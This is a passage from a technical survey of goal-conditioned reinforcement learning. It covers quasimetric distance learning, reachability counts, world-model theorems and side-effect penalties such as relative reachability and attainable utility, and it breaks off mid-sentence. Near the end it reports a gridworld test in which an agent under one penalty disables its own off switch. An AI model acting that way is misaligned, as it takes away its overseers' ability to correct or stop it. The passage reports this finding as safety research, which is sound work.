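Recent work mostly uses OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. In the "stitch" versions, each run is short, so the agent has to combine parts of several runs to reach a distant goal.

*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) introduces MQE, which learns distances by looking more than one step ahead. It picks a later state on a recorded run as a waypoint, then moves the estimated distance from the current state to the goal towards the time the run took to reach the waypoint plus the estimated distance from the waypoint to the goal. Another term pushes the distance from a state towards the distance after its best action. Across 19 datasets, MQE succeeded in 36.3% of attempts, compared with 18.7% for the next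 best method and 9.8% for QRL. In a maze that takes up to 4,000 steps to cross, it succeeded in 27.6% of attempts after training on short pieces, while no other method exceeded 0.5%. With waypoints only one step ahead, its success rate on a giant humanoid maze fell from 26.5% to zero, so accurate single steps were not enough for the network to learn useful distances across the whole maze.

Yamada and colleagues' method, ReQRL, uses the reachable set itself in training. QRL's constraint covers only the steps in the data and doesn't account for what the agent could do by combining actions. For example, a car can't move sideways, but it can end up slightly to one side by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing. ReQRL estimates the set of moves that an agent can make in a fixed number of steps, then requires the best of these moves to reduce the distance to the goal by exactly that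 many steps. A separate constraint discourages distances that would lead the agent into walls.

The following success rates (%) are for the giant mazes with short recorded runs. GAS is a recent method that uses a graph instead of a quasimetric to join runs.

| Robot | QRL | MQE | ReQRL | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 59 | 59 | 81 | 71 |
| Four-legged | 0 | 35 | 67 | 72 |
| Humanoid | 0 | 27 | 79 | 83 |

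The MQE figures come from Zheng and colleagues, and the rest come from Yamada and colleagues. The agents in Yamada and colleagues' work also use a separate policy for short stretches, so the better distance is probably not the only reason for the improvement. ReQRL did best in mazes for a simulated car. In the giant maze with longer recordings, it succeeded in 60% of runs, compared with 40% for GAS.

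ReQRL uses reachable sets, but its estimates would not help compare how many options different states offer. It fits one linear model of movement to all the data, so the estimated set has the same size and shape in every state and only its centre changes. The walls, which make some places more confined than others, are handled by a separate constraint.

*Dual Advantage Fields* (Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) uses the form that universal value functions began with, in which the value is the product of a state vector and a goal vector, V(s,g) = ψ(s)·φ(g). The value then rises fastest when the state vector changes in the direction of φ(g). The method learns how each action changes the state vector and prefers actions whose change points along φ(g). On nine OGBench tasks, it beat a version that learned the value of each action directly by 7 to 41 percentage points. It succeeded in 81%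 of runs on scene, a robot-arm task, but in 48% in the large humanoid maze with short recordings, where ReQRL succeeded in 89%.

*ChronoSRL* (2026) adds temporal structure through what it trains the network to predict, rather than by enforcing a particular geometry such as a quasimetric.

### What an average over goals means

Averaging over goals gives a different quantity in each of these geometries. Start with a squared Euclidean distance between state vectors. Let z_s be the vector for s and z̄ the average vector of all n states. Then

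(1/n) × the sum over g of ‖z_s − z_g‖² = ‖z_s − z̄‖² + (1/n) × the sum over g of ‖z_g − z̄‖²

This follows from writing z_s − z_g as (z_s − z̄) − (z_g − z̄), where z̄ is the mean of all the vectors. Squaring this and averaging over goals removes the cross term, because the deviations from z̄ add up to zero. The average of ‖z_g − z̄‖² is the same for every state, so a state's average squared distance to the goals depends only on how far its vector is from z̄.

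*Inference via Interpolation* (2024) plans by computing likely waypoints between contrastive representations, under assumptions that make the waypoints follow a Gaussian distribution. *MoMo* (2026) assumes that the representations of all states form a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction. If the cloud is centred at zero, the average squared distance from one state's vector to the others is the squared length of that vector plus a constant. A linear read-out could miss this quantity even though the network's features determine it, because a squared length is not a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

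Distance from the centre can measure how central a state is, but not how many states are reachable from it. The five squares can be placed one unit apart on a line, as the single steps between them suggest. The table compares the average squared distances on this line with the average quasimetric distances from a network that gives every unreachable goal a distance of 20. Both averages include the agent's own square.

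| Square | Other squares reachable | Average squared Euclidean distance | Average quasimetric distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 12.2 |

By squared Euclidean distance, square 4 looks as good as square 2 and better than square 1, even though the agent can't climb back up the ledge from there. The quasimetric average separates the two sides of the ledge because each unreachable goal is assigned a distance of 20, so the average mostly reflects how many goals are unreachable. But the 20 is arbitrary. If it were 3, squares 1 and 4 would both have an average of 2.

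For a contrastive critic, the average is a divergence. Leave out the action for simplicity, and let each goal count as often as it occurs in the data. Then

the sum over g of p(g) × log [ p(g | s) / p(g) ] = −D(p ‖ p(· | s))

where D is the KL divergence. Some versions of the training objective add an unknown constant, which doesn't affect the ranking of states. A state scores best when its own future looks like the data as a whole, and worst when its future leaves out states that are common in the data. Because the critic is a product of two vectors, this average is again a linear read-out of the first one. A linear read-out can therefore succeed perfectly and still recover typicality instead of a number of options.

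This average varies between states only because of the logarithm. Without it, the average of p(g | s)/p(g) is 1 for every state, because the probabilities of one behaviour's future visits sum to 1. Contrastive features can also help estimate empowerment, but that requires averaging over the states that follow each action, not over all states in the data.

The divergence depends on where the recorded agent tends to go, as well as where it can go. In the example of the hub with three exits, all three exits could be equally common in the data because many runs start at them. If the agent picks each exit a third of the time, the divergence is zero, ignoring time spent at the hub, and the hub gets the best possible score. If it picks one exit 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the divergence is 2.85 bits, although the hub still has three exits.

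The divergence would be infinite if the recorded agent never took a particular exit, or if even one goal were unreachable. An exact average would therefore be infinite whether a state had lost access to one goal or to nearly all of them. A real network's scores are finite, so its average would depend on how strongly training had pushed down the scores of goals that never followed that state in the recorded data.

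Subtracting each goal's score for itself does not change this. For one fixed behaviour, the average successor distance is D(p ‖ p(· | s)) plus a constant. Getting a count requires converting each distance to e^(−d_SD) before summing, so that unreachable goals contribute 0 instead of infinity.

Discounting the cost of each step has a similar effect. In the values that Zemtsov and colleagues use, a goal d steps away is worth −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), so an unreachable goal is worth −1/(1 − γ), or −100 at a discount of 0.99. If V̄(s) is the exact average over all n states, the discounted reachability count is

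D(s) = n × (1 + (1 − γ) × V̄(s)) − 1

For square 4 at a discount of 0.9, V̄ is −6.2, and the formula gives 0.9, as before.

This also suggests how an agent could act on the count. Their agent compares actions by how far each one moves the state vector along the goal vector. If it used the average goal vector instead, it would prefer the action that leads to the highest discounted reachability count. Ordinary training gives the agent no reason to avoid the ledge at a fork where both branches are equally good for its current goal. With exact values, giving this preference a small weight would make the agent avoid the ledge.

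### Errors that distort a count

Because unreachable goals have finite values, values can be averaged across goals, but far goals become hard to tell from unreachable ones. At a discount of 0.99, a goal 500 steps away has a value of −99.3 and an unreachable one has a value of −100, so an error of less than 1% is enough to confuse them. A maze that takes thousands of steps to cross contains many goals at least this far away.

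Learned values often have errors much larger than that. In *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, Bagatella and Martius trained agents on data from exploration without set goals, in a maze, a kitchen and two other simulated environments. They looked for false peaks, which are states other than the goal where the learned value is higher than at any state one step away. An agent that always moves to the best neighbouring state would get stuck there. They prove that optimal goal values never have false peaks, so each one must be an estimation error. In most of the environments, runs that avoided false peaks were more likely to succeed.

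Planning several steps ahead with a learned model lets an agent escape a small false peak in its value estimates, but larger errors remain. In the maze, high values spread to places that were still many steps from the goal. To correct this, Bagatella and Martius sampled states from the data, connected pairs with short estimated distances and combined the short-range values along paths between them. This raised success rates in the two environments with the longest journeys.

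A small false peak in the learned values can trap the agent while hardly changing a sum over thousands of goals. A region of inflated values can add a whole room to the reachable set, though it may do little harm on most journeys. Success at reaching goals is therefore weak evidence that a count based on the same values would be right. Short-range values tend to be more accurate, so a count of states within a few steps should be more reliable than a count of every state the agent could ever reach.

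As it stands, the graph correction would not fix the total count. It keeps only the shortest connections that still join the agent's state to its goal, which assumes a route exists. If the goal were unreachable, the correction would keep raising the limit on connection length until it included a false connection, making the goal appear reachable.

Zheng and colleagues compared maps of the distances that different methods learned in a large maze. One method gave low distances only in a small region around the goal, so a count of reachable states based on it would miss most of the maze. Its map and the one from Myers and colleagues' method both resembled straight-line distance, which would make squares just behind a wall seem too close. QRL and the contrastive critic produced patchy maps, and MQE's map followed the layout best. These are judgements by eye for a single goal, and nobody used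 the maps to count reachable states.

A network's goal representations can cause problems even when its values are exact. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* gives the example of a fork in the road, where goals with equal values can require opposite moves. Suppose a network represents each goal on a number line only by its distance. Querying it for every goal still gives the correct count of 2k goals within k steps, but counting the distinct representations gives only k, because goals at the same distance in opposite directions share a representation.

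In OGBench tasks where a robot arm moves cubes, agents also did worse because they lacked information about which action to take. Policies received exact subgoals from an optimal route, and the learned values mostly rose along that route, as they should. Yet policies that used a goal representation learned from values succeeded far less often than policies that learned their own representation. Such an agent can have values that correctly show a goal is reachable and still fail to reach it.

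## Does reaching many goals require an agent to keep track of its options?

If an agent's learned values are accurate, an experimenter can use them to work out how many states the agent can reach. Several recent theorems show that agents that do well at certain long, complicated goals must contain a model of their environment, and such a model determines which states can be reached from every state. But the theorems don't show that the agent works out how large those sets are. Whether knowing the sizes would help the agent depends on when it learns its goal.

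### Recovering the world from an agent's choices

Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. An experimenter wants to find out whether the robot has learned this, but she can only watch what it does. She gives it a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a blue button and then open the door on at most three of ten pushes, or press a red button and then open the door on more than three of ten. The robot can't change how the door behaves, so its best choice is the button for the likelier outcome.

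With a limit of three openings, the blue alternative has a 65% chance of success and the red one 35%. With a limit of two, blue has a 38% chance and red 62%. A robot that always picks the alternative more likely to succeed therefore presses red for limits up to two and blue for limits of three or more. The experimenter raises the limit from zero, notes where the robot switches, and concludes that the door opens on about three pushes in ten.

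In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that one can use goals like these to recover the probability of every transition in an environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules stay the same over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and does not choose at random.

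A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps that the agent must complete in order. Each push counts as two steps (making the push and getting the result) and the button counts as one, so ten pushes give a depth of 21. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it falls short. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

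|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the sticky door and a robot with a failure rate of zero, the error is at most 0.145 with ten pushes and 0.046 with a hundred. The bound is also 0.145 with a failure rate of 0.9 and a hundred pushes, so a robot that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on long goals has the same bound as one that achieves the best possible rate on short goals. If P is 0 or 1, the bound is zero, so the method recovers deterministic transitions exactly.

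The result is different for an agent that only has to achieve goals on its next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its choices need not narrow down what the transition probabilities could be. Their proof considers a world where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, whatever those effects are, so the choices contain no information about them.

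Many goal-reaching agents are trained to reach a single state at any later time, a kind of goal that neither result covers. Such a goal has depth 1, where the bound guarantees nothing. An agent could be perfect at all these goals without knowing anything about its world. The theorem's setting has no discount or deadline, so moving at random is enough in a finite world where every state can be reached from every other, because the agent will eventually reach them all. Discounting changes this, because moving at random takes time. In a deterministic world, exact discounted values already determine the transitions, since the states one step away are the ones with a value of γ.

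Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents took between 500 and 10,000 random steps, built a model from what happened, and planned with that model. A simpler version of the method then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table shows the average error over ten agents.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
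|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped much less for agents with little experience, probably because most of the error was in the agents' own models. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But the agents had explicit models from the start, so the experiment shows that the method can extract a model, but not that agents trained without an explicit model learn one.

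Richens and colleagues say that the agent's policy encodes the model. In the terms used here, they have shown that the model is recoverable, because their method queries the agent without looking at its internal features. They also point out that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

### Random choices, hidden states and partial knowledge

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below 1/2. This kind of question requires that limit because a robot that chooses between two alternatives by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices contain no information.

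Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most three openings in ten pushes" covers 176 different sequences of results, whereas he compares just two sequences, such as the door opening once and the door staying shut several times in a row. The sticky door has a 30% chance of opening on the next push, a 34% chance of staying shut three times in a row, and a 24% chance of staying shut four times in a row. An optimal robot therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures. The experimenter can conclude from these two choices alone that the door opens between 28% and 32% of the time.

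The theorem holds even if the agent can't see which state it is in. The goals refer to the true states, and after the first action, an agent can achieve them as well as possible by moving at random, so it needs knowledge only for the first choice between the two alternatives. Cifuentes notes that in this setting the agent can achieve a goal without being aware of it, and that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. If the goals referred to observations instead of true states, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities at all.

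A blind agent of this kind can have a world model without knowing how many options it currently has. An experimenter could use its choices to draw the whole map and count the states within three steps of each square. But the agent doesn't know which square it is on, so it can't tell how many states are within three steps of it now.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces the limit on failure at every goal with a limit on average failure, which fits the experiment by Richens and colleagues better. He also proves a result about memory when the agent sees only part of its state. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the next door is likely to open after one and unlikely to open after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must bet the same way both times, so it does badly after at least one of them. An agent with a low enough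 average failure must therefore have different memories after the two histories. The result covers only distinctions that matter for some goal in the test, and Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can cover distinctions the goals never test.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent is good at everything. They consider agents that choose without randomness, using only the current state and goal. If such an agent is not optimal, they prove, no failure rate below 1 holds for all goals at every depth. They therefore look for guarantees about single transitions. If an agent has a failure rate below 1/2 on a set of goals that test one transition, the error for that transition is at most

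1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

In a test at depth 100, this gave a limit of 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the earlier theorem.

Lu and colleagues' method accepts a transition only if its true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply, so whoever runs the test must already know that probability or have a good estimate of it. But the test does find the parts of the world where an agent is reliable. Lu and colleagues gave an agent two errands in a maze of 625 squares. In the first, a key and a door were at transitions that had passed the test, and the agent took a nearly optimal route. In the second, it had to fetch a pen and write on paper at transitions that had failed, and it wandered and often got stuck in loops.

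### From a transition model to a count

The reachable set is easy to compute from the transition probabilities. Starting from one state, we mark every state that some action leads to with probability above zero, then do the same from each newly marked state. After k rounds, we have marked every state the agent can reach within k steps. A transition model also shows whether the agent can stay in its current state, so it determines POWER and empowerment, which a table of goal values does not.

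Recovering the count this way takes about 14,000 questions in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Such an environment has 2,000 transition probabilities, and with up to 100 attempts per transition, an efficient search needs about seven questions for each. An agent with goal values would need to answer only 19 questions for the experimenter to work out the discounted reachability count of one state. In both cases, the experimenter does the counting from the agent's answers.

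The original theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which makes the undiscounted reachability count the same everywhere. The theorem therefore applies only where that count can't help the agent decide where to go. The proof needs this assumption because the agent has to return and try the same transition repeatedly. In the five-square maze, the agent can drop from square 3 to square 4 only once, so a goal that requires ten drops is impossible and the agent's choice of button reveals nothing.

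Suppose the maze is changed so that an attempt to climb back up the ledge succeeds once in a thousand tries. The agent can now get from any square to any other, so the theorem applies. The number of other squares it can reach from square 4 rises from one to four, but the discounted count, at a discount of 0.9, rises only from 0.9 to 0.92. Even an optimal agent would not bet that an attempt would succeed unless the experimenter asked about at least 693 attempts. With shorter goals, the recovered model would have no way up the ledge, and the count for square 4 would still be one. Richens and colleagues likewise note that agents with limited goals need not learn rare transitions, but a single rare transition can affect a count of reachable states more than all the common ones.

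A model that is reliable only in places has a similar problem. The agent can reach the states along any route whose transitions have passed Lu and colleagues' test and are clearly possible. It may also be able to reach other states through parts of the world where its model is unreliable. The reliable parts of the model therefore give a minimum for the number of states the agent can reach, and the true number could be much higher.

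An agent with a perfect model still doesn't need to count the states it can reach. It could store the transitions, search for a route each time it receives a goal, and stop as soon as it finds one. Nayebi's results also don't determine how the agent stores what it knows. He proves that if two agents have low failure on the same tests and neither makes unnecessary distinctions, each agent's memory can be translated into the other's. One agent could store its position as a set of switches, and the other could store the number of reachable states along with whatever else it needs to identify the position. The translation would be exact, but a researcher would find the count much more easily in the second agent.

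### When the agent learns its goal

An agent that knows its goal needs only the values for that goal to choose an action. It picks the action that leads to the state with the highest value, or the highest expected value if actions have random results. This choice doesn't depend on the values for other goals or on how many other goals there are.

Now suppose the agent must move before it knows its goal. Each goal g has a probability p(g), and the agent will learn which one it has after the move. The best move leads to the state s′ with the highest

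sum over g of p(g) × V(s′,g)

or the highest expected value of this sum if the move has random results. This is the average goal value. If every state is a goal and all are equally likely, it ranks states in the same order as the discounted reachability count, so the agent should choose the move that leads to the highest count. POWER follows the same logic, with reward functions in place of goals.

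In a simple example, three rooms are equally likely to be the goal. The agent can enter the first room directly or go to a hub, from which all three rooms are one step away. It can't leave a room once it has entered. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent knows from the start that the first room is the goal, going straight there is worth 0.9 and going by the hub is worth 0.81. If it learns the goal after its first move, going by the hub is still worth 0.81, because the agent can go from there to whichever room is the goal. Going straight to the first room is then worth 0.3, because that room is the goal one time in three. If the agent never learns the goal, it has to guess which room to enter, even at the hub.

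| When the agent learns the goal | Value of going to the first room | Value of going to the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first move, and it is the first room | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| After the first move | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| Never | 0.3 | 0.27 |

So the hub's options are valuable only if the agent learns something that helps it choose between them before it has to choose. If the goal became known after the second move and the agent couldn't wait at the hub, it would have to enter a room before learning the goal, and the hub would lose its advantage.

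The advantage also depends on the locks. If the agent could walk back from the first room to the hub, entering that room would be worth 0.79, only slightly less than the hub's 0.81. The agent should then gamble on the first room if the room has more than a 47% chance of being the goal, compared with more than 90% when the locks are in place. A late goal therefore gives an agent a strong reason to avoid irreversible moves, but only a weak reason to prefer central places over others that it can easily leave.

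If one of the three rooms were out of reach from the hub, the hub's value would fall from 0.81 to 0.54, in proportion to the number of rooms within reach. But reaching more rooms does not always give a state a higher average goal value. Two rooms each one step away contribute 1.8 to the sum, while three rooms each seven steps away contribute 1.43. When goals have unequal probabilities, one likely goal can also add more to the average than ten unlikely ones.

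### What a late goal forces an agent to learn

Training could include late goals by leaving the agent's goal input blank for the first move. An agent that learns action values would then have to learn that, when the goal is blank, going to the hub is worth 0.81 and going to the first room is worth 0.3. These are average goal values, apart from the discount for the first step. The experimenter could read them directly from the network's output instead of running the network on every goal and averaging the outputs.

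An agent that learns only which action to take needs less. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does well in both must have a different memory in each when it reaches that state.

For late goals, the theorem shows how little the agent has to remember. Suppose two mazes have identical forks two steps from the start. One maze has the hub on the left and a single locked room on the right, and the other has them reversed. Before the fork, the agent passes a map that shows which maze it is in. At the fork, the better choice is worth 0.81 and the worse one 0.3. If the agent's value at the start is within 0.05 of the best possible in both mazes, the formula from Yamin and colleagues implies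 that someone who saw only the agent's memory at the fork could, in principle, identify the maze at least 88% of the time.

But that memory needs to contain only "left" or "right". If two mazes both have the hub on the left, but one hub leads to three rooms and the other to thirty, the agent should make the same move in both. The theorem doesn't require its memory to distinguish them, at least not for that choice. Yamin and colleagues make the general point that two environments can follow different rules and still be interchangeable for an agent if the same actions are best in both for every relevant goal.

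The size of the average would matter only if training offered more varied choices. Suppose the room on the right branch is replaced with a lottery that the agent wins with a known probability. An agent that does well should go to the hub only when the average goal value there is higher than that probability. An experimenter could then vary the probability to find the point where the agent switches, and so recover the average.

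Nayebi proves a result of this kind for an agent's predictions about what it will observe, and the same arithmetic applies to average goal values. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, a perfect agent's choices determine the average to within 0.05. If the agent's average failure rate is 1%, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15. A single lottery with a fixed chance would show only whether the average was above or below that chance.

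Yamin and colleagues also prove a result about values that is closer to how goal-reaching agents train. If an agent's memory contains enough information to predict its best values for a suitable set of one-step goals, it also contains enough to approximately reconstruct the transitions from the current state. One such goal is to be in a certain room after the next move. The set of goals limits what an experimenter can reconstruct. If none of the goals distinguishes between two rooms, the memory may not contain enough information to tell which of them the agent would enter, so a count of rooms based on that memory could be too low.

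### Agents whose tasks change or arrive one at a time

Household robots often face late goals, because they receive their next task only after finishing the current one. In an example from Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, a robot has to clear a dining table with a plate on it. The quickest solution is to move the plate to the desk, but putting it in the kitchen sink makes later tasks cheaper. Dhakal and colleagues want the robot to minimise the cost of the current task plus the average cost of the next one:

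average future cost of s = sum over tasks τ of P(τ) × cost of τ starting from s

Apart from measuring cost instead of discounted success, this is the average that an agent with a late goal needs.

Computing the average during a task would take too long, so Dhakal and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it. Each simulated environment had coloured blocks and regions, and 20 to 25 possible tasks, such as moving a certain block to the red region. A planner solved the tasks from 200 random arrangements in each environment, and the network learned to predict the average cost from a description of the arrangement. For a new task, the robot compares several ways of completing it and picks the one with the lowest total of actual cost and predicted future cost. This reduced overall costs by 5%, or by 11% when the robot could also rearrange the blocks before it received any task.

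Here a network represents an average over goals for each state, and the robot acts on it. The network was trained to output this average, so the experiment shows that the average is learnable and useful, but not that an agent would develop it by practising one goal at a time. The average also works only if the robot can complete every task from every arrangement, since one impossible task would make it infinite.

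Later work applied the same idea to more realistic settings. In *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (2024), positions are continuous, so the robot has to decide exactly where to put an object. It generates several plans for the current task, adds the predicted future cost to the cost of each, and chooses the plan with the lowest total. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) applies the approach to large simulated homes. In both papers, the robot can also prepare before it has a task by looking for the state with the lowest expected cost.

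A different experiment changed an agent's goal partway through a run. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that trained on a wide range of simulated games, where the goal never changed during a run. For 500 test tasks, the experimenters made the runs 50% longer than usual, changed the goal after the first third, and scored only the part after the change. The agent did almost exactly as well as a copy whose internal state they reset when the goal changed.

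The agent could therefore drop one goal and take up another, although it had never had to do so in training. But the reset erased only the agent's memory, so the comparison can't show whether pursuing the first goal had left the agent in a good position for the second. To find out, the experimenters would have had to compare ways of achieving the first goal that left different numbers of goals within reach. The agent's training gave it no reason to prefer the ways that left more, because no training run had continued with a new goal.

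## Can values over many goals measure the options an agent destroys?

A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase, and its designer can't list everything it must not break. But once the vase is broken, the robot can't reach any goal that involves it. The designer could therefore compute the robot's values for many goals and subtract a penalty from its reward when those values fall. From 2018 to 2022, several AI safety researchers used this idea to prevent *side effects*, needless changes an agent makes to its surroundings while pursuing a goal.

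Their experiments test whether values over many goals reveal lost options. The designer adds a penalty for losing options to the reward, so the experiments don't show whether an agent would protect its options without one.

### One vase or a hundred

Let s be the current state and b a *baseline*, the state the designer compares it with. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(s; b)

where β is the weight of the penalty and d measures how far s departs from b. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compare three measures, the first two based on reachability R:

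unreachability = 1 − R(s; b)

relative reachability = (1/n) × the sum over all n states x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

attainable utility = (1/m) × the sum over m reward functions r of |V_r(b) − V_r(s)|

V_r(s) is the best value that any policy can obtain from s under r. The attainable utility measure comes from *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), a method Turner presents in his thesis. AUP penalises gains as well as losses, and its reward functions can be random.

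Unreachability depends only on how reachable a single state is, the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a room with a hundred intact vases. Once the agent breaks one vase, it can never return to the baseline, so R is 0 and the penalty is 1, its maximum. Breaking the other ninety-nine adds nothing to the penalty. If a task requires an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, the agent incurs the full penalty at that step, and the penalty can't discourage further damage.

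The relative reachability penalty increases with the damage. Two vases have four combinations of broken and intact. An agent that has broken one vase can still reach two of these combinations, so without discounting its penalty is 1/2. After it breaks both, the penalty is 3/4. The penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2^k, because each broken vase halves the number of reachable states. The second vase adds 1/4 to the penalty, but the tenth adds less than 1/1,000. The base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states would fall by one bit per vase, so a penalty based on it would treat each vase equally.

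Relative reachability also depends on which states the agent has lost. In the five-square maze with the ledge, at a discount of 0.9, it gives a penalty of 0.54 for dropping from square 3 to square 4 instead of standing still. The discounted reachability count, including the agent's own square and divided by five, falls by only 0.50. The drop brings squares 4 and 5 closer, which partly offsets the loss in the count but doesn't reduce the penalty.

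Relative reachability can register a loss even when the number of reachable states stays the same. If the agent breaks the left vase when the baseline has only the right one broken, it can reach two states, as many as from the baseline, but relative reachability is 1/4. Krakovna and colleagues make the same objection to a penalty on lost empowerment, since an agent could break one thing, save another and keep its empowerment unchanged. An agent that encoded only the number of states it can reach would lack the information to compute relative reachability.

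### The Box gridworld and the choice of baseline

In the Box gridworld, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays forever. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Both routes make the starting state unreachable, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it, so unreachability is 1 on both routes and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability is higher with the box in the corner, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is anywhere else.

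Two other gridworlds test the choice of baseline. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and the agent should leave the dish alone. In Vase, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, and should not put the vase back on the belt afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues tried three baselines: the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted (inaction), and the state that would have resulted if it had skipped only its latest action (stepwise inaction).

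| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Only undiscounted | Fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Only undiscounted | Pass |
| Inaction | Attainable utility | Pass | Fail | Pass |
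| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent takes the sushi off the belt because the person would otherwise eat it, which would make some states unreachable. With the unreachability measure, the agent leaves the sushi alone, but only because the penalty is always at its maximum and so can't influence the agent. With the inaction baseline, the agent saves the vase, collects its reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

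Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight β separately for each penalty and gridworld, using a hidden score that included side effects. A pass therefore shows that some weight works, but a designer who couldn't measure the side effects might not have found it.

In another test, the agent could disable its off switch. With the inaction baseline, an agent penalised using relative reachability disabled it, because staying on increases what the agent can reach and the measure does not penalise gains. An agent penalised using attainable utility, which does penalise gains, did not disable it. Turner argues for penalising gains so that people can still correct the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that this can also discourage useful changes.

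### Future tasks and the cost of all pairs

Relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. A world with a billion states has 10^18 pairs, far too many to store in a table. A UVFA replaces the table with one network. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) tested whether the network was good enough.

They reward the agent for the tasks it could still do next:

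bonus(s) = β × c(s) × the average of V(s,g) over all goals g

The term c(s) is 1 if the current task ends at s and 1 − γ otherwise, because 1 − γ is treated as the chance that the task ends at any given step. If every state is equally likely to be the next goal, the average is (1 + D(s))/n, so the bonus directly rewards a higher D(s), the discounted reachability count.

This bonus also gives the agent a reason to interfere. Suppose the world will change irreversibly from one state to another unless the agent prevents it. At a discount of 0.9, the bonus favours preventing the change unless the later state is at least ten times as likely as the earlier one to be the next goal.

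To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start, and they reward the first agent for a future goal only when both agents have reached it. In a deterministic world, the value of each goal becomes the smaller of V(s,g) and V(b,g), which creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They prove that an agent with no current task then can't do better than follow the baseline policy.

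The table shows the average number of sushi interferences or side effects per run. Vase here is a simpler gridworld with a vase on the shortest path. In Soko-coin, the agent collects coins and may push two or three boxes into places where they get stuck.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
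| Future tasks, exact values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks and baseline, exact values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, UVFA | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks and baseline, UVFA | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The UVFA solved the memory problem, but about a quarter of the side effects remained with two boxes and a third with three. Network errors probably explain only part of this, since the UVFA agents also discounted future rewards more steeply and, in Soko-coin, trained for a tenth as many runs.

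The network multiplied a state vector of length 5 by a goal vector and passed the result through a sigmoid, which is nonlinear, so the average goal value was not a linear function of the state vector. Krakovna and colleagues estimated the average by querying a sample of ten goals. A UVFA avoids storing a value for every state-goal pair, but it still needs many queries for each average.

The right baseline remains unclear. Suppose an agent opens a door to go to the shop, and the wind will break a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. Under stepwise inaction, the baseline includes the broken vase once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run the baseline from the start of the task. But in the 2018 experiments, this kind of baseline led agents to put the vase back on the belt, and the 2020 gridworlds did not include that test.

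Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive a similar bonus for an agent that doesn't yet know what its designer wants. At each step, the designer reveals the true reward function with probability p. Until then, the best policy maximises

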